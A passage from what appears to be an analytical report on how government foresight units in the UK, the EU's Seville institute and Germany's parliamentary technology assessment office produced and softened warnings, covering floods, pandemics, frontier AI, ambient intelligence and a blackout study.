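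A mix of responses could cut the worst yearly losses from rivers and the sea from about £20 billion to about £2 billion, still double the 2004 level. The new engineering would cost between £22 billion and £75 billion by the 2080s. In one scenario, relying on engineering alone would cost £52 billion, compared with £22 billion if the government also used measures such as land-use planning. Lower global emissions would help a great deal, but mostly after 2050.

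The team said its estimates for flooding from overwhelmed city drains were much less reliable than those for rivers and coasts. The floods of summer 2007 justified that caution. Heavy rain flooded tens of thousands of English homes and businesses, and Michael Pitt's official review estimated that surface water, rather than rivers, caused about two thirds of the flooding. It is too early to properly test the main estimates, which are for the 2080s.

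### Why the government acted on it

Defra, the environment department, sponsored the project and was responsible for responding to its warning. Defra minister Elliot Morley promised an action plan in his preface to the summary. Foresight's *Flood and Coastal Defence Action Plan* gave tasks a named owner and a completion date, although the date for some was only "ongoing with periodic review". Defra could use the findings at once because it was already preparing a new flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*, which came out in 2005. Serious floods in 2000 had also made the subject hard to ignore.

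The loss was stated in pounds, so the Treasury could compare it with other claims on its money. The Treasury cited the project when it announced in 2007 that spending on floods and coastal erosion would rise from £600 million to £800 million by 2010–11, as the Government Office for Science's *Foresight Project* (2011) shows. Other evidence mattered too, and one official put Foresight's share of the influence on the new flood strategy at "30 to 40 per cent".

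The fullest study of the project's influence is *From flood science to flood policy* (Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues, 2013). Three of the four researchers had worked on the project, so the fourth, an Oxford engineer, and an assistant did the searches and the survey. They counted citations and wrote to 23 people and organisations involved in flood policy. All 15 that replied mentioned significant strengths. Even so, the researchers concluded that civil servants already favoured moving from building flood walls to managing risk, and that the project had made this change respectable and sped it up but had not created it.

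Their explanation suggests that reporting the bad news took less courage than it first appears. Engineers and flood researchers were glad to hear that the danger was growing, because "More flooding meant more budget!" Nearly every UK flood researcher had taken part, so hardly anyone was left to dispute the results. Defra had also ruled out policy recommendations from the start, and Penning-Rowsell and colleagues believed that the government would have ignored a more argumentative report.

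Still, the finding was partly unwelcome. Some senior Defra officials opposed the project at first, and one person involved thought the department did not want to examine its current policies openly. The project's central conclusion was that those policies could not continue. The Treasury might also have objected, because it would have to find the money, so the team took care to persuade it that the cost was manageable. The summary described an increase of £10 million to £30 million each year on a river and coastal budget of about £500 million. That sounds small, but it would raise the annual bill to between £700 million and £1.1 billion after 20 years and, by the same arithmetic, to between £1 billion and £2 billion after 50.

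One person who knew the project said the team had presented its results in a "deliberately confusing" way so as not to alarm the Treasury. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes a team softening its own warning. An official later said the real need for spending would probably be twice what Foresight had predicted. The team may have had to choose between a figure the Treasury would accept and one closer to the truth. The success also did not last. By 2010, one of the people surveyed pointed out that new spending cuts had not followed the project's funding recommendations.

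### The infectious diseases project and Covid-19

The Office of Science and Innovation's *Infectious Diseases* (2006) summarised another large Foresight project, which Defra also sponsored. According to the UK government's later review, the experts looked up to 25 years ahead at diseases of people, animals and plants, so the 2020 pandemic fell well within that period. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published the summary among its evidence.

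The programme's risk analysts identified the right kind of danger. They asked experts about six categories: people, animals and plants, each in the UK and in Africa. In five of the six, the experts saw a high risk of new diseases from other species, including wild ones, according to *Foresight project*, a page by Innogen, the research institute behind the analysis. The closest known relatives of the virus that causes Covid-19 are found in bats, although scientists still dispute how it reached people. The project also commissioned studies of handheld tests and of genetic methods for identifying new pathogens. During the pandemic, British households used hundreds of millions of home tests, and British laboratories were among the world leaders in sequencing the virus's genome.

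But by the start of 2020 the government had not built the testing capacity it needed. On 12 March officials stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospital, largely because laboratories could not process enough samples. The main new investment after the 2006 report had been £1.5 million over three years for the Biochip, a handheld device for identifying animal and plant diseases in the field. Defra, which sponsored the Foresight project, was responsible for those diseases. The health department, which would have had to pay for mass testing of people, was not the sponsor, and the project seems to have had little influence outside Defra's remit.

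Spending on infectious diseases was also harder to argue for. The flood team could point to £1.4 billion of damage in an average year. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, put the cost of the government's Covid measures at about £376 billion. Even if such a pandemic came only once a century, that would average nearly £4 billion a year, but in 99 of those years no loss would appear in any department's accounts. The infectious diseases team had also spread its evidence over more than 60 documents, on subjects from influenza to potato blight, so a busy minister would have struggled to find the main point.

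Foresight does not deserve most of the blame. The government had many other warnings and had a plan for pandemic influenza. The Covid inquiry later found that it had planned for the wrong pandemic, partly because of groupthink. The 2006 project did not prevent that mistake, even though its experts had described new animal diseases in general terms.

### What the 2008 review measured

Two years after the infectious diseases report, Foresight commissioned an outside review of its first eight projects under the new model. For *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) carried out about fifty interviews, surveyed researchers and users online, and searched the web and newspapers for references to each project. They ranked the flooding and obesity projects highest, finding consistent and major effects in most sectors. They placed the infectious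 diseases project in the next group and the electromagnetic spectrum project last.

These rankings measure influence. The reviewers counted citations, new strategies, new institutions and money, and did not test whether the projects' forecasts were right. They could hardly have done so in 2008, since most of the forecasts looked decades ahead. But a reader could easily take "major impact" as a sign of quality, and the obesity project shows why that is risky.

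In 2007 the project's modellers extended existing trends and estimated that 47 percent of men and 36 percent of women aged 21 to 60 would be obese by 2025. The Health Survey for England found that about 29 percent of all adults were obese in 2022. The age groups differ slightly, and government action after the report may have helped a little, but the forecast for men was far too high. The report was still a useful warning about a real problem, though its influence was no guide to the size of the error.

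The review also contains rare evidence of how findings get softened. A few researchers described political pressure over which academics to choose or over the tone of politically sensitive findings. Most accepted this as part of working for government. Some major departments refused to take part in projects relevant to them. Dunleavy and colleagues recommended protecting project teams from pressure to widen their scope and, because peer review was weak, having outside experts check the work. They said less about protecting a team's conclusions.

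Before starting a project, the office now asks whether the project has a clear customer in government, whether the time is right and whether it could inform an identifiable policy, according to the Government Office for Science's *Foresight projects*. The chief scientific adviser makes the final choice. These criteria reflect the lessons of the flooding project and probably prevent many reports that nobody would read. They also make it hard to start work on a danger that every department would rather avoid, because the project would have no customer. A unit meant to surface bad news would need to exempt some projects from these criteria.

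### Two horizon scanning teams

By 2014 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had set up its own horizon scanning team after a review by the senior official Jon Day. The House of Commons science committee criticised the separation between this team and Foresight, and wanted more outsiders to challenge the government's work. According to *Science Policy UK*, a blog that summarised the committee's report, officials also used terms such as horizon scanning and futures analysis loosely, sometimes interchangeably.

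Two teams can be safer than one if they answer to different people, because a minister who buries one team's finding may not control the other. Both of these teams worked for the centre of the same government, so they had little of that protection. Having two teams also made it easier for each to assume that the other was watching a given danger. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science later ran a joint horizon scanning programme, which has since ended.

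### The AI scenarios of 2023

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, on what the most capable AI systems might do by 2030. The paper was part of the government's preparation for hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The 1994 panels had looked for promising research, whereas this paper focused on risks. As with floods, the government wanted to be warned. Rishi Sunak had made AI safety a personal cause, so a paper that played down the danger would have been more awkward to deliver than one that stressed it.

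The office's staff and outside experts started from five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. They combined these into five scenarios. In one, powerful and unpredictable AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human help) appear in the late 2020s as open models that anyone can download. In others, automation disrupts jobs, malicious tools spread, or a system becomes too general for anyone to test fully. In the mildest, progress is disappointing and investors move their money elsewhere. The office did not present these as predictions. It judged that there was not enough evidence to rule out a threat to human existence from future AI, although many experts thought this very unlikely.

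Three years later, some of this can be checked. Agents came earlier than in the scenario, and by 2025 companies were already selling ones that write and run software over many steps. In late 2026 the strongest agents still come from companies that do not let anyone download their models, so the scenario has so far been wrong about their source. The office was closer on misuse. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, with the agent doing most of the work.

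The mildest scenario already underestimates AI capability. It describes the best systems of 2030 as having only just moved beyond advanced versions of the text and image generators of 2023. Yet in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. Investors could still be disappointed by 2030 for reasons other than weak technology.

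The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of the 11 Danish occupations studied. Four years before 2030, AI has already passed the capability level in the mildest scenario, so a minister who planned for that scenario in 2023 would have been underprepared.

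## The European Commission's foresight institute in Seville

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws and funds research. From 1994 it took advice on future technology from the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS) in Seville. The institute was part of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, so unlike the US Office of Technology Assessment, it worked for the executive. Some of the departments it advised paid companies and universities to develop the technologies it studied, and much of the Joint Research Centre's budget came from the same multi-year research programmes.

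The institute's information technology unit had the task of "alerting its clients" to the social and economic effects of new technologies, as Jean-Claude Burgelman of the institute wrote in the preface to Punie's *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life* (2003). Ambient intelligence is the idea that computers will disappear into walls, clothes, cars and furniture, recognise the people around them and respond to their needs. American researchers had worked on a similar idea, ubiquitous computing, since 1988. Between 2001 and 2006 the institute wrote about ambient intelligence for several commissions, and the results differ a great deal.

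### The scenarios of 2001

A group of industry executives and academics called ISTAG advised the Commission on its information technology research. In 1999 the group urged the Commission to "start creating an ambient intelligence landscape" in Europe, and the idea soon entered the research plans for 2000 and 2001. In May 2000 the group commissioned scenarios of life in such a landscape. The institute developed them with the Directorate-General for Information Society, which ran the research funding. According to *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), the scenarios were meant to focus discussion of what the EU's next research programme should support.

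The project reported to a working group chaired by Martin Schuurmans, an executive at the Dutch electronics company Philips, which was promoting ambient intelligence. The list of 35 participants includes 12 people from large technology, telecoms and car companies and three officials from the funding department. One participant came from a technology assessment institute, in Vienna. Nobody on the list came from a data protection authority, a consumer organisation or a trade union.

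The group wrote four short stories set in 2010:

- Maria, a business traveller, wears a computer on her wrist that deals with the identity checks as she walks through immigration. It also gives her access to a hire car and a hotel room that adjusts to her taste. After a tense meeting her heart monitor tells her to rest, and she pours herself a large gin and tonic.
- Dimitrios has a "Digital Me" in his clothes that answers calls in a copy of his voice. It stalls his wife while he has coffee, and tells a stranger's device where to find heart medicine without revealing who Dimitrios is.
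- Carmen asks for a lift to work and the system finds a driver, whom it pays automatically. Her fridge helps with the shopping, and the city lowers speed limits when pollution rises.
- Annette and Solomon study the environment in a room that acts as a tutor, plans their day and asks Solomon's permission to fetch his records from another such room.

Ducatel and colleagues arranged the stories along two scales, from efficient to sociable and from individual to communal. Every combination describes a world in which ambient intelligence works and people have accepted it, so the four stories could only show different kinds of success. The UK's 2004 flood scenarios, by contrast, could show four levels of damage.

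The experts did warn that technology was moving faster than regulation, and that ambient intelligence could easily start to feel like "them controlling us". They wanted an off switch within everyone's reach and "precautionary research" on privacy, control and social cohesion. The longer versions of the stories, in the annexes, are darker than the ones that open the report. Dimitrios's wife hates his device and suspects him of leading parallel lives, and his provider has lost some of his data in a server crash. The annex on Maria lists identity theft and people locked out of their own services as possible "show stoppers". An official who read only the opening stories would have missed all of this.

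Ducatel and colleagues also treated these dangers mainly as obstacles to public acceptance. They listed desirable features, including the off switch, as things society would need to accept the technology. Their research proposals on privacy included biometrics and "genetic-based methods", which would require people to hand over still more sensitive data.

The report was more frank about money. The experts could not find a convincing way for companies to earn back the cost of the fast networks that the stories needed. The annex on Maria describes a hypothetical boom in software agents (programs that act for their owners) in which American firms take the profits because they have better technology and easier access to risk capital. Even so, the report concluded overall that ambient intelligence offered "a strong starting point for giving direction to research" over the next five years.

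### The criticism of 2003

Two years later Yves Punie, a researcher at the institute, examined the same vision in a paper for a different client, a network of nine universities and research institutes led from the London School of Economics. The Commission had funded the network to study information technology in everyday life. The paper carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the Commission's views.

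Punie asked who was promoting the vision and what it took for granted, much as researchers at ITAS in Karlsruhe do in their vision assessments. He traced the promise of an easier life back to the electric home of a century earlier, and recalled more recent disappointments such as videotext, an early online service. European governments invested heavily in it in the 1980s, but it failed almost everywhere except France. Punie found that the 2001 scenarios showed ideal users in a nearly perfect world with few breakdowns or quarrels. Writing about ambient intelligence also largely ignored housework, which takes up much of people's time at home.

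Punie's most important argument is that a system can anticipate what people want only if it stores a detailed record of what they have done, so the service and the surveillance depend on the same data. Invisible computers make this worse, because people can't easily control a device they can't see. Software agents also become harder to predict as they learn, which is a much more pressing problem with today's AI agents than it was with the software of 2003.

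The 2001 report had proposed design principles that put people first. Punie welcomed them but doubted that they would affect research. Wright (2005), in *The dark side of ambient intelligence*, surveyed projects in Europe, the United States and Japan. Perhaps a quarter of the European projects dealt with privacy, security, identity or trust to some extent, so the principles had apparently not reached most of the researchers.

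Punie's paper looks for "challenges and bottlenecks" and recommends linking technical research with social research. It does not suggest spending less on ambient intelligence. Its criticism is more thorough than that of 2001, but still mostly about how to make the technology succeed.

### The dark scenarios

The clearest warning came from a project called Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence (SWAMI). It began in February 2005 and was due to run for 18 months, according to *FP6 project targets 'safeguards in a world of ambient intelligence'* in Times Higher Education. *The potential dangers of Ambient Intelligence*, on the EU's research website CORDIS, lists the Seville institute as one of five partners. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany coordinated the work, and the other partners were the Technical Research Centre of Finland, the Free University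 of Brussels and Trilateral Research, a London consultancy. The Commission's own work programme had called for a study of privacy, identity and security, according to the project description on CORDIS.

The partners began by reading what the promoters of ambient intelligence had written. Friedewald, Vildjiounaite and colleagues (2005), in *Privacy, Identity and Security in Ambient Intelligence*, screened more than 70 research projects and technology plans. For each scenario they looked at who the characters were, where they were and what they were doing, as well as what information moved, how much the system decided and which technology it used. Many of the scenarios assumed that the necessary networks would be everywhere.

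The partners then wrote four dark scenarios, stories of how the technology could go wrong. *Dark scenarios* (2010), a chapter in the project's book edited by Wright and colleagues, explains the method:

1. Review existing projects and scenarios, and discuss the main threats with outside experts.
2. Agree the outlines of four contrasting stories at an internal workshop, and write them up.
3. Do a technology check, to see whether each device in the stories is probable.
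4. Do a reality check, by looking for press reports of similar events.
5. Have all the partners review every story and cut whatever is doubtful or irrelevant.
6. Analyse each story's technologies, applications, driving forces and risks, and work out how existing law would apply.
7. Present the stories and the analysis to a second group of experts.

The two checks are the most useful part of the method for anyone who has to defend a warning, because a sceptical official can look up the evidence for each step of a story. For example, the partners cited a 2005 news story about a nun and a terrorist watch list to support a scenario in which police wrongly suspect a man because he fits a computer profile.

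Paul Sebastiani works from home for a security company. He leaves his study open one day, and a folded carpet stops the door from closing automatically. His teenage son Ricardo holds a printed picture of Paul's iris up to the computer's scanner, an old model that can't tell a picture from a living eye. Ricardo gets past the parental controls and spends 200 euros. Meanwhile, blackmailers have shut down the house's security systems, and the police have asked Paul's employer for his data. Paul's boss postpones his promotion.

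Paul's wife Maruja has told her shopping software to find a funny present for a friend. During a sales presentation it sends her an advertisement for a sex-related product, which she accidentally puts on the big screen. She loses her train of thought and fails to close the deal. The office's automatic minutes record only sound, so her boss concludes that she was badly prepared. Later she walks through a park in a blouse borrowed from her friend Claire, a wealthy woman who lives alone. A gang reads the radio tag in the fabric, hacks the shop's customer database and finds Claire's address. They assume that she is out and break in, but she is at home, and one of them punches her.

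The story is more specific than a general statement that privacy is at risk. Each device does more or less what its makers intended, and the harm comes from a carpet, an old scanner or a borrowed blouse. The legal analysis then looks at gaps in people's protection. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, for instance, but a victim cannot take a company to the court in Strasbourg and has to bring a case against a state for failing to prevent the abuse. The EU's 1995 data protection directive closed part of that gap by covering companies as well.

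CORDIS's *Personal data protection vital to future civil liberties* summarises the other three scenarios. A hacker turns all the traffic lights green and causes a crash involving a bus full of pensioners. A company that trades in personal data tries to hide a theft and ends up in court. On a morning news programme, campaigners fight against profiling.

The partners proposed technological, socio-economic and legal safeguards. The technological ones, in the chapter *Safeguards* (2010), start from collecting as little data as possible. They proposed that shops erase the data on a garment's tag after the sale, and that devices store summaries instead of raw recordings. They wanted to restrict cameras and body sensors to safety uses until better protection existed. They admitted that it is hard to define the minimum data an application needs, and that a system full of video can't offer anonymity.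 The socio-economic proposals included better education and press coverage of the risks. The legal proposals would make openness about data processing the norm, with outright bans in some cases.

### What came true

By 2010 little of the 2001 vision existed as described. Some airports had automatic passport gates, and London and Stockholm charged drivers to enter the centre. Uber had only just started in San Francisco. The experts had doubted that computers would understand everyday speech by 2010, and Apple did not launch its voice assistant Siri until 2011.

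Much more of this technology exists now. People pay with their watches, order shared cars from their phones and hold video calls with live translation. Software can copy a person's voice, as Dimitrios's device did. But in 2019 criminals reportedly used a copied voice to trick the head of a British energy company into sending them €220,000. The report had listed crime among the issues raised by Dimitrios's story, but in the story his copied voice only helps him.

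Several events in the dark scenarios have close real-world parallels. In 2017 German hackers fooled the iris scanner on a Samsung phone with a printed photograph and a contact lens. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016, and the company paid them and kept the theft quiet for a year. Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief.

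Other dark predictions look like false alarms so far. Many clothing chains now use radio tags, but burglaries like Claire's do not seem to have followed. In 2014 researchers in Michigan took control of real traffic lights, with the road agency's permission. They could change the lights, but a separate safety device prevented them from giving green to conflicting directions. The partners' technology check would have been stronger if they had asked what already prevents such an accident.

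Both sets of scenarios also missed the smartphone's central role. In them, computers vanish into the surroundings and people communicate with them through a wrist device. In reality, most people carry a visible screen, and much of the data about them comes from apps, searches and web pages. SWAMI based its stories on the technologies in the promoters' plans, so it repeated their mistake. The 2001 report also listed mobile phones among Europe's strengths, but Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014 after Apple and Google had taken over the market. A unit that writes dark scenarios should include at least one in which the promoted technology loses to something else.

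### The warnings and the money

| Date | Warnings and studies | Funding decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2000 | | Ambient intelligence enters the EU's research plans |
| February 2001 | The institute publishes the four scenarios | |
| June 2002 | | EU adopts its sixth research programme, with €3.6 billion for information technology |
| September 2003 | Punie's paper | |
| February 2005 | SWAMI begins | |
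| April 2005 | | Commission proposes the seventh programme |
| July 2006 | SWAMI ends | |
| December 2006 | | EU adopts the seventh programme, with about €9 billion for information technology |

Only part of these sums went to ambient intelligence. Still, the only study that could have influenced the decision of June 2002 was the one written to support the vision. Punie's criticism came 15 months after the decision. By the time SWAMI reported its results, the EU had spent hundreds of millions of euros on the technology. The partners delivered their final report, Wright and Ahonen's *Safeguards in a world of ambient intelligence (SWAMI)* (2006), after the Commission had proposed the next programme but before the EU adopted it, so the report could still influence the detailed research plans.

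The warning may also have influenced policy. In 2009 the Commission recommended that shops switch off the tags in their goods at the till unless the customer agreed to keep them on or an assessment found no likely threat to privacy. SWAMI had proposed something similar, but the Commission had also held a public consultation on the tags in 2006, so the recommendation can't be credited to the project alone.

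### Did the commission decide the result?

The institute's staff saw the dangers in 2001 and wrote about them, but put the most vivid ones in an annex to a report meant to guide spending. When the Commission later asked for risks, the institute helped produce *Safeguards in a world of ambient intelligence* (2008), which, according to its abstract, opens with the words "This book is a warning". Burgelman helped compile the 2001 scenarios and also introduced Punie's criticism of them, so neither the people nor the outlook had changed completely in between. The assignment seems to have shaped the result more than the staff did, by determining which worries became the main subject and who took part.

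It also limited the warning. SWAMI's official objective was to find safeguards, and Friedewald and colleagues began by asking what the success of ambient intelligence would depend on. Nobody had asked the partners whether the EU should fund the technology at all.

One pair of studies is weak evidence, however. Punie wrote the 2003 paper and worked on SWAMI but did not compile the 2001 report, so Punie's involvement could explain why the later studies were critical. SWAMI also had four other partners, including a university with expertise in law. By 2005, surveillance had also increased after the attacks of September 2001, and online fraud had grown.

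The order of the studies may also be natural, since a technology's promoters usually have to describe it before anyone can work out how it might go wrong. Ducatel and colleagues had asked for research on privacy, and SWAMI roughly provided it. On this view the system worked, only slowly. But the Commission could have ordered dark scenarios in May 2000 along with the hopeful ones, because the technology check and the reality check need only technical knowledge and a news archive. Waiting four years made the warning better informed, but the EU made its main funding decision before it arrived.

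### Seville today

The Joint Research Centre reorganised its institutes by subject in 2016, and the name IPTS disappeared. The Seville site stayed open and now does much work on AI. In 2018 the Commission launched AI Watch, a joint service of the research centre and the Commission's digital department, to track how Europe was developing and using AI. The digital department succeeded the one that helped write the 2001 scenarios, and it still promotes the technologies it asks researchers to monitor.

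The Seville institute's best-known task today is closer to inspection than to foresight. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened there in April 2023, helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, by examining how the largest platforms and search engines choose what people see. The Commission can demand data from these companies and fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover, so the centre's experts have far better access to evidence than SWAMI's partners, who worked from research papers and press reports. The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, has its own enforcers, whom the Joint Research Centre advises.

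The centre's client wants to know when a platform is breaking the law, so it welcomes bad news about platforms. But inspecting platforms gives nobody in Seville a reason to question the Commission's own AI plans, for example by asking whether Europe will need the very large AI computing centres for which the Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025.

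## ITAS in Karlsruhe and the German parliament's technology assessment office

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) is part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a public research university in south-west Germany. According to *ITAS*, a profile on a German research website, more than 100 scientists work at the institute, from engineers to philosophers, and their clients include German ministries and the European Commission. ITAS also runs the much smaller Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials), which serves the lower house of the national parliament. Armin Grunwald, a physicist and philosopher, became head of ITAS in 1999 and has also headed TAB since 2002.

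The German parties argued for 16 years about whether to have such an office. The conservative opposition proposed one in 1973, and many members saw the new American office as a model. By the late 1980s the Social Democrats wanted a unit of about 15 people inside parliament, while the Greens wanted a foundation that politicians and outside experts would lead together. The governing coalition decided in 1989 to hire an outside research institution instead. One reason was to keep the parties from influencing who worked there, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beratungskapazität Technikfolgenabschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2002), a review of the office's first decade.

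The contract went to Karlsruhe's nuclear research centre, the forerunner of KIT. Germany was bitterly divided over nuclear power, so the rules for TAB had to protect it from its operator as well as from parliament. The research centre appoints the head with the committee's agreement. The head alone picks the staff and answers for the findings, and neither the centre nor the Bundestag may tell staff what to conclude. The contract usually runs for five years, after which the committee can choose another operator. ITAS won the latest one in 2023 and will run TAB until 2028, as KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) announced. Having to reapply gives the operator some reason to please its client, but that client includes the opposition as well as the governing parties.

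### Choosing topics and approving reports

Only committees and parliamentary groups (the parties' organisations in the Bundestag) can propose a study. TAB's staff comment on whether each proposal is feasible. Rapporteurs, one research committee member from each parliamentary group, then choose by consensus, and the full committee makes the formal decision. TAB's *Working method* describes these steps. In 2026 the groups and committees submitted about 50 proposals. The research committee approved three full projects and nine short studies, and TAB will cover six more topics in short briefs.

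The US office's board needed support from both parties, but the German consensus rule goes further because any one group can hold up a topic. A single party could block a subject that embarrasses it without a vote. The far-right AfD, which opposes Germany's climate policy, has sat in the Bundestag since 2017, yet TAB has published studies on low-carbon industry, shipping and aviation. So the veto has not kept climate policy off the programme, though outsiders cannot easily see which other topics it may have stopped.

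After the committee approves a study, TAB's staff commission reports from outside experts. On disputed questions they may order two reports or ask a second expert to comment on the first report. In 2002 outside reports took half of TAB's annual budget of about €2 million. The staff then write their own final report and show it to the rapporteurs, whose comments they work into the text before the committee approves it. The rapporteurs also decide whether the report becomes an official Bundestag paper, which sends it to other committees for debate.

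Readers normally see only the finished version, so they can't tell whether the politicians' comments corrected a mistake or softened a warning. The rules protect the staff's independence, but pressure would be hardest to detect at this stage.

The procedure also affects the tone. TAB offers the Bundestag several options with their likely consequences, and the Bundestag's review states that TAB's aim is to weigh opportunities and risks, not to give early warning of technological risks. This makes it easier for every group to accept a report, but it also means nobody has formally asked TAB to raise an alarm. Groups that accept a report may still disagree about what to do. After a study of biotechnology in developing countries, the Greens refused to join the other large groups' motion because of one passage they found too friendly to genetic engineering.

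Reaching consensus takes time. For the reports that the Bundestag printed between 1993 and 2001, an average of 30 months passed between the committee's decision and the finished text, including any time a topic spent waiting for free staff. Printing took another five months and parliament's deliberations about 13 more, for a total of roughly four years. The slowest study, on moving traffic from road to rail, took 66 months, partly because members kept changing the plan.

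Elections add a further delay. After the early election of February 2025, the rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September, and only then could they consider several reports that were ready for approval (TAB, 2026). The reports were delayed because the people who approve them had left office, without anyone having to suppress them.

### Bad news about a space plane and fusion power

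Despite the cautious procedure, TAB has delivered some unwelcome findings. Its first large study, finished in 1992, examined Sänger, a planned German two-stage space plane that would take off from a runway and fly back for reuse. The research ministry was funding hypersonic flight research with Sänger as its goal. TAB's staff concluded that developing a working vehicle made sense only if Germany wanted a much more ambitious space programme. They offered three ways to continue the research, and the Bundestag chose the one that cut work specific to Sänger and compared the plane with other designs.

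In 1996 the rapporteurs asked the government how it had acted on this decision, and within the month it replied that it had redirected the research. The cost of German reunification probably made the cut easier. The advice to keep other designs open has held up well, since later successful reusable rockets, such as SpaceX's Falcon 9, take off and land vertically.

In a more recent study of nuclear fusion, TAB's staff found that basic questions about materials, cost and the place of fusion plants in a renewable power system were still open, and that no relevant contribution to Germany's climate targets was in sight. TAB published this even though KIT, which operates it, is one of Germany's main centres of fusion research. The governing parties did not lower their ambitions, and their 2025 coalition agreement says that the world's first fusion reactor should stand in Germany. Funding research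 on a distant technology can still be sensible, but ministers can't claim they weren't told how distant fusion is.

### The blackout study

TAB's best-known warning came out in 2011. The research committee had asked what would happen if the power failed across several German states for at least two weeks. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, in *What happens during a blackout*, worked through the consequences for one sector after another:

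- Trains and lifts stop immediately, and landline phones and the internet fail. Mobile phone masts have batteries, but these soon run out.
- Petrol stations can't pump fuel, which emergency vehicles and backup generators need.
- Water pumps stop, so people can't flush toilets and fires become harder to fight.
- Shops run out of food within days, and farm animals in closed sheds die without ventilation.
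- Hospitals keep going on generators at first, but within a week medical care largely breaks down, even with help from the region.

The main lesson is that backups depend on each other. A hospital generator needs diesel, which takes a working phone to order and a working pump and a driver to deliver. So a plan that looks adequate for each sector alone can fail when all of them lose power together. Petermann and colleagues wrote that it would be "nearly impossible to prevent a collapse of all of society", and that public awareness of the risk was still at an early stage.

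The Bundestag published the study as one of its own papers, so the rapporteurs of all groups had accepted this language. It appeared weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when Germans were already arguing about their power supply, which probably helped it find readers. The UN's disaster risk office cites it in *Power Outage/ or Blackout*, and German journalists returned to it during the energy crisis of 2022. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the consequences of large scale blackouts*, recommends it as the most comprehensive analysis of its kind. TAB now examines three infrastructure systems in each cycle of a standing "resilience radar" for parliament, beginning with energy, food and transport. The radar continues the same line of work, although it would be hard to prove that the blackout study led to it.

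Real blackouts support much of the study. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, trains stopped and phone networks failed within hours, much as the study had described. Power returned within a day, so the blackout didn't test what the study said about the second week. Puerto Rico provides a better test. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of the island had no grid power for months, and the government's official estimate is that 2,975 people died as a result of the storm. Society there suffered terribly but did not collapse. The island received outside help and many people owned generators, so the comparison isn't exact, but the study's most quoted sentence was probably too strong.

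The blackout study is also an easier case than fusion, because blackouts have no backers who would lose money from an honest report. The warning mainly embarrassed authorities and companies that had prepared too little, and no party had a reason to defend poor preparation.

### Vision assessment

ITAS has developed a method called vision assessment for studying the backers of new technologies such as fusion. The term goes back to a book that Grunwald edited in 2000 with the Dutch political scientist John Grin, on how shared pictures of the future steer the development of technology. The institute then developed the method in response to debates about nanotechnology. Ordinary technology assessment examines how a technology will affect people, but in the early 2000s most of the promised nanotechnology products did not exist. Frey, Dobroc and colleagues (2022) explain in *Vision Assessment*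 that researchers therefore began to study the debate itself and its effects.

People kept asking ITAS how to carry out such a study without being a specialist, according to ITAS's *"Vision Assessment" in practice* (2023). The answer was a short guide by Schneider (2023) and colleagues. It has no fixed procedure, but its questions can be put in a practical order, here with nanotechnology as the example:

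1. Find out which visions are circulating. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A US government brochure of 1999 promised that the new science would change how people made almost everything. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that self-copying machines could destroy life on Earth.
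2. Find out who carries them, what power these people have and who is missing. President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology programme in January 2000. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, supported the programme but argued that Drexler's machines could not work. Workers who would handle the new materials had little part in the early debate.
3. Work out what each vision assumes. What problem is the technology supposed to solve, by when, and is there evidence that the means exist? Drexler's vision assumed that a machine could place atoms precisely and quickly enough to build large objects. The brochure assumed that control over matter would translate into useful products.
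4. Trace what the vision does now. Frey and colleagues report that stories about tiny robots influenced funding, investment and public acceptance even among people who did not take them literally. The stories were vague enough for each group to read its own hopes or fears into them.
5. Bring the results into the debate. The guide suggests workshops that develop alternative futures with people who had no voice before, and advice to funders so that they don't base decisions on oversimplified visions. TAB devoted its newsletter of June 2003 to utopias and visions of nanotechnology, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2025) records.

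In this case the fourth step explains how a funding agency can gain from an exciting story without believing it and then lose control of it, which a feasibility check would miss. The tiny robots that attracted politicians to nanotechnology also frightened the public. In 2003, after newspapers had reported fears that self-copying machines would turn the world into "grey goo", the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the field. The academies found no evidence that such machines were likely in the foreseeable future, and drew attention to free nanoparticles instead. More than two decades later nobody has built the robots, but nanotechnology is used in computer chips, sunscreens and the Covid vaccines.

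Unlike the dark scenarios that the Seville institute helped to write, vision assessment starts from stories that other people are already telling.

### Does it replace judging the risk?

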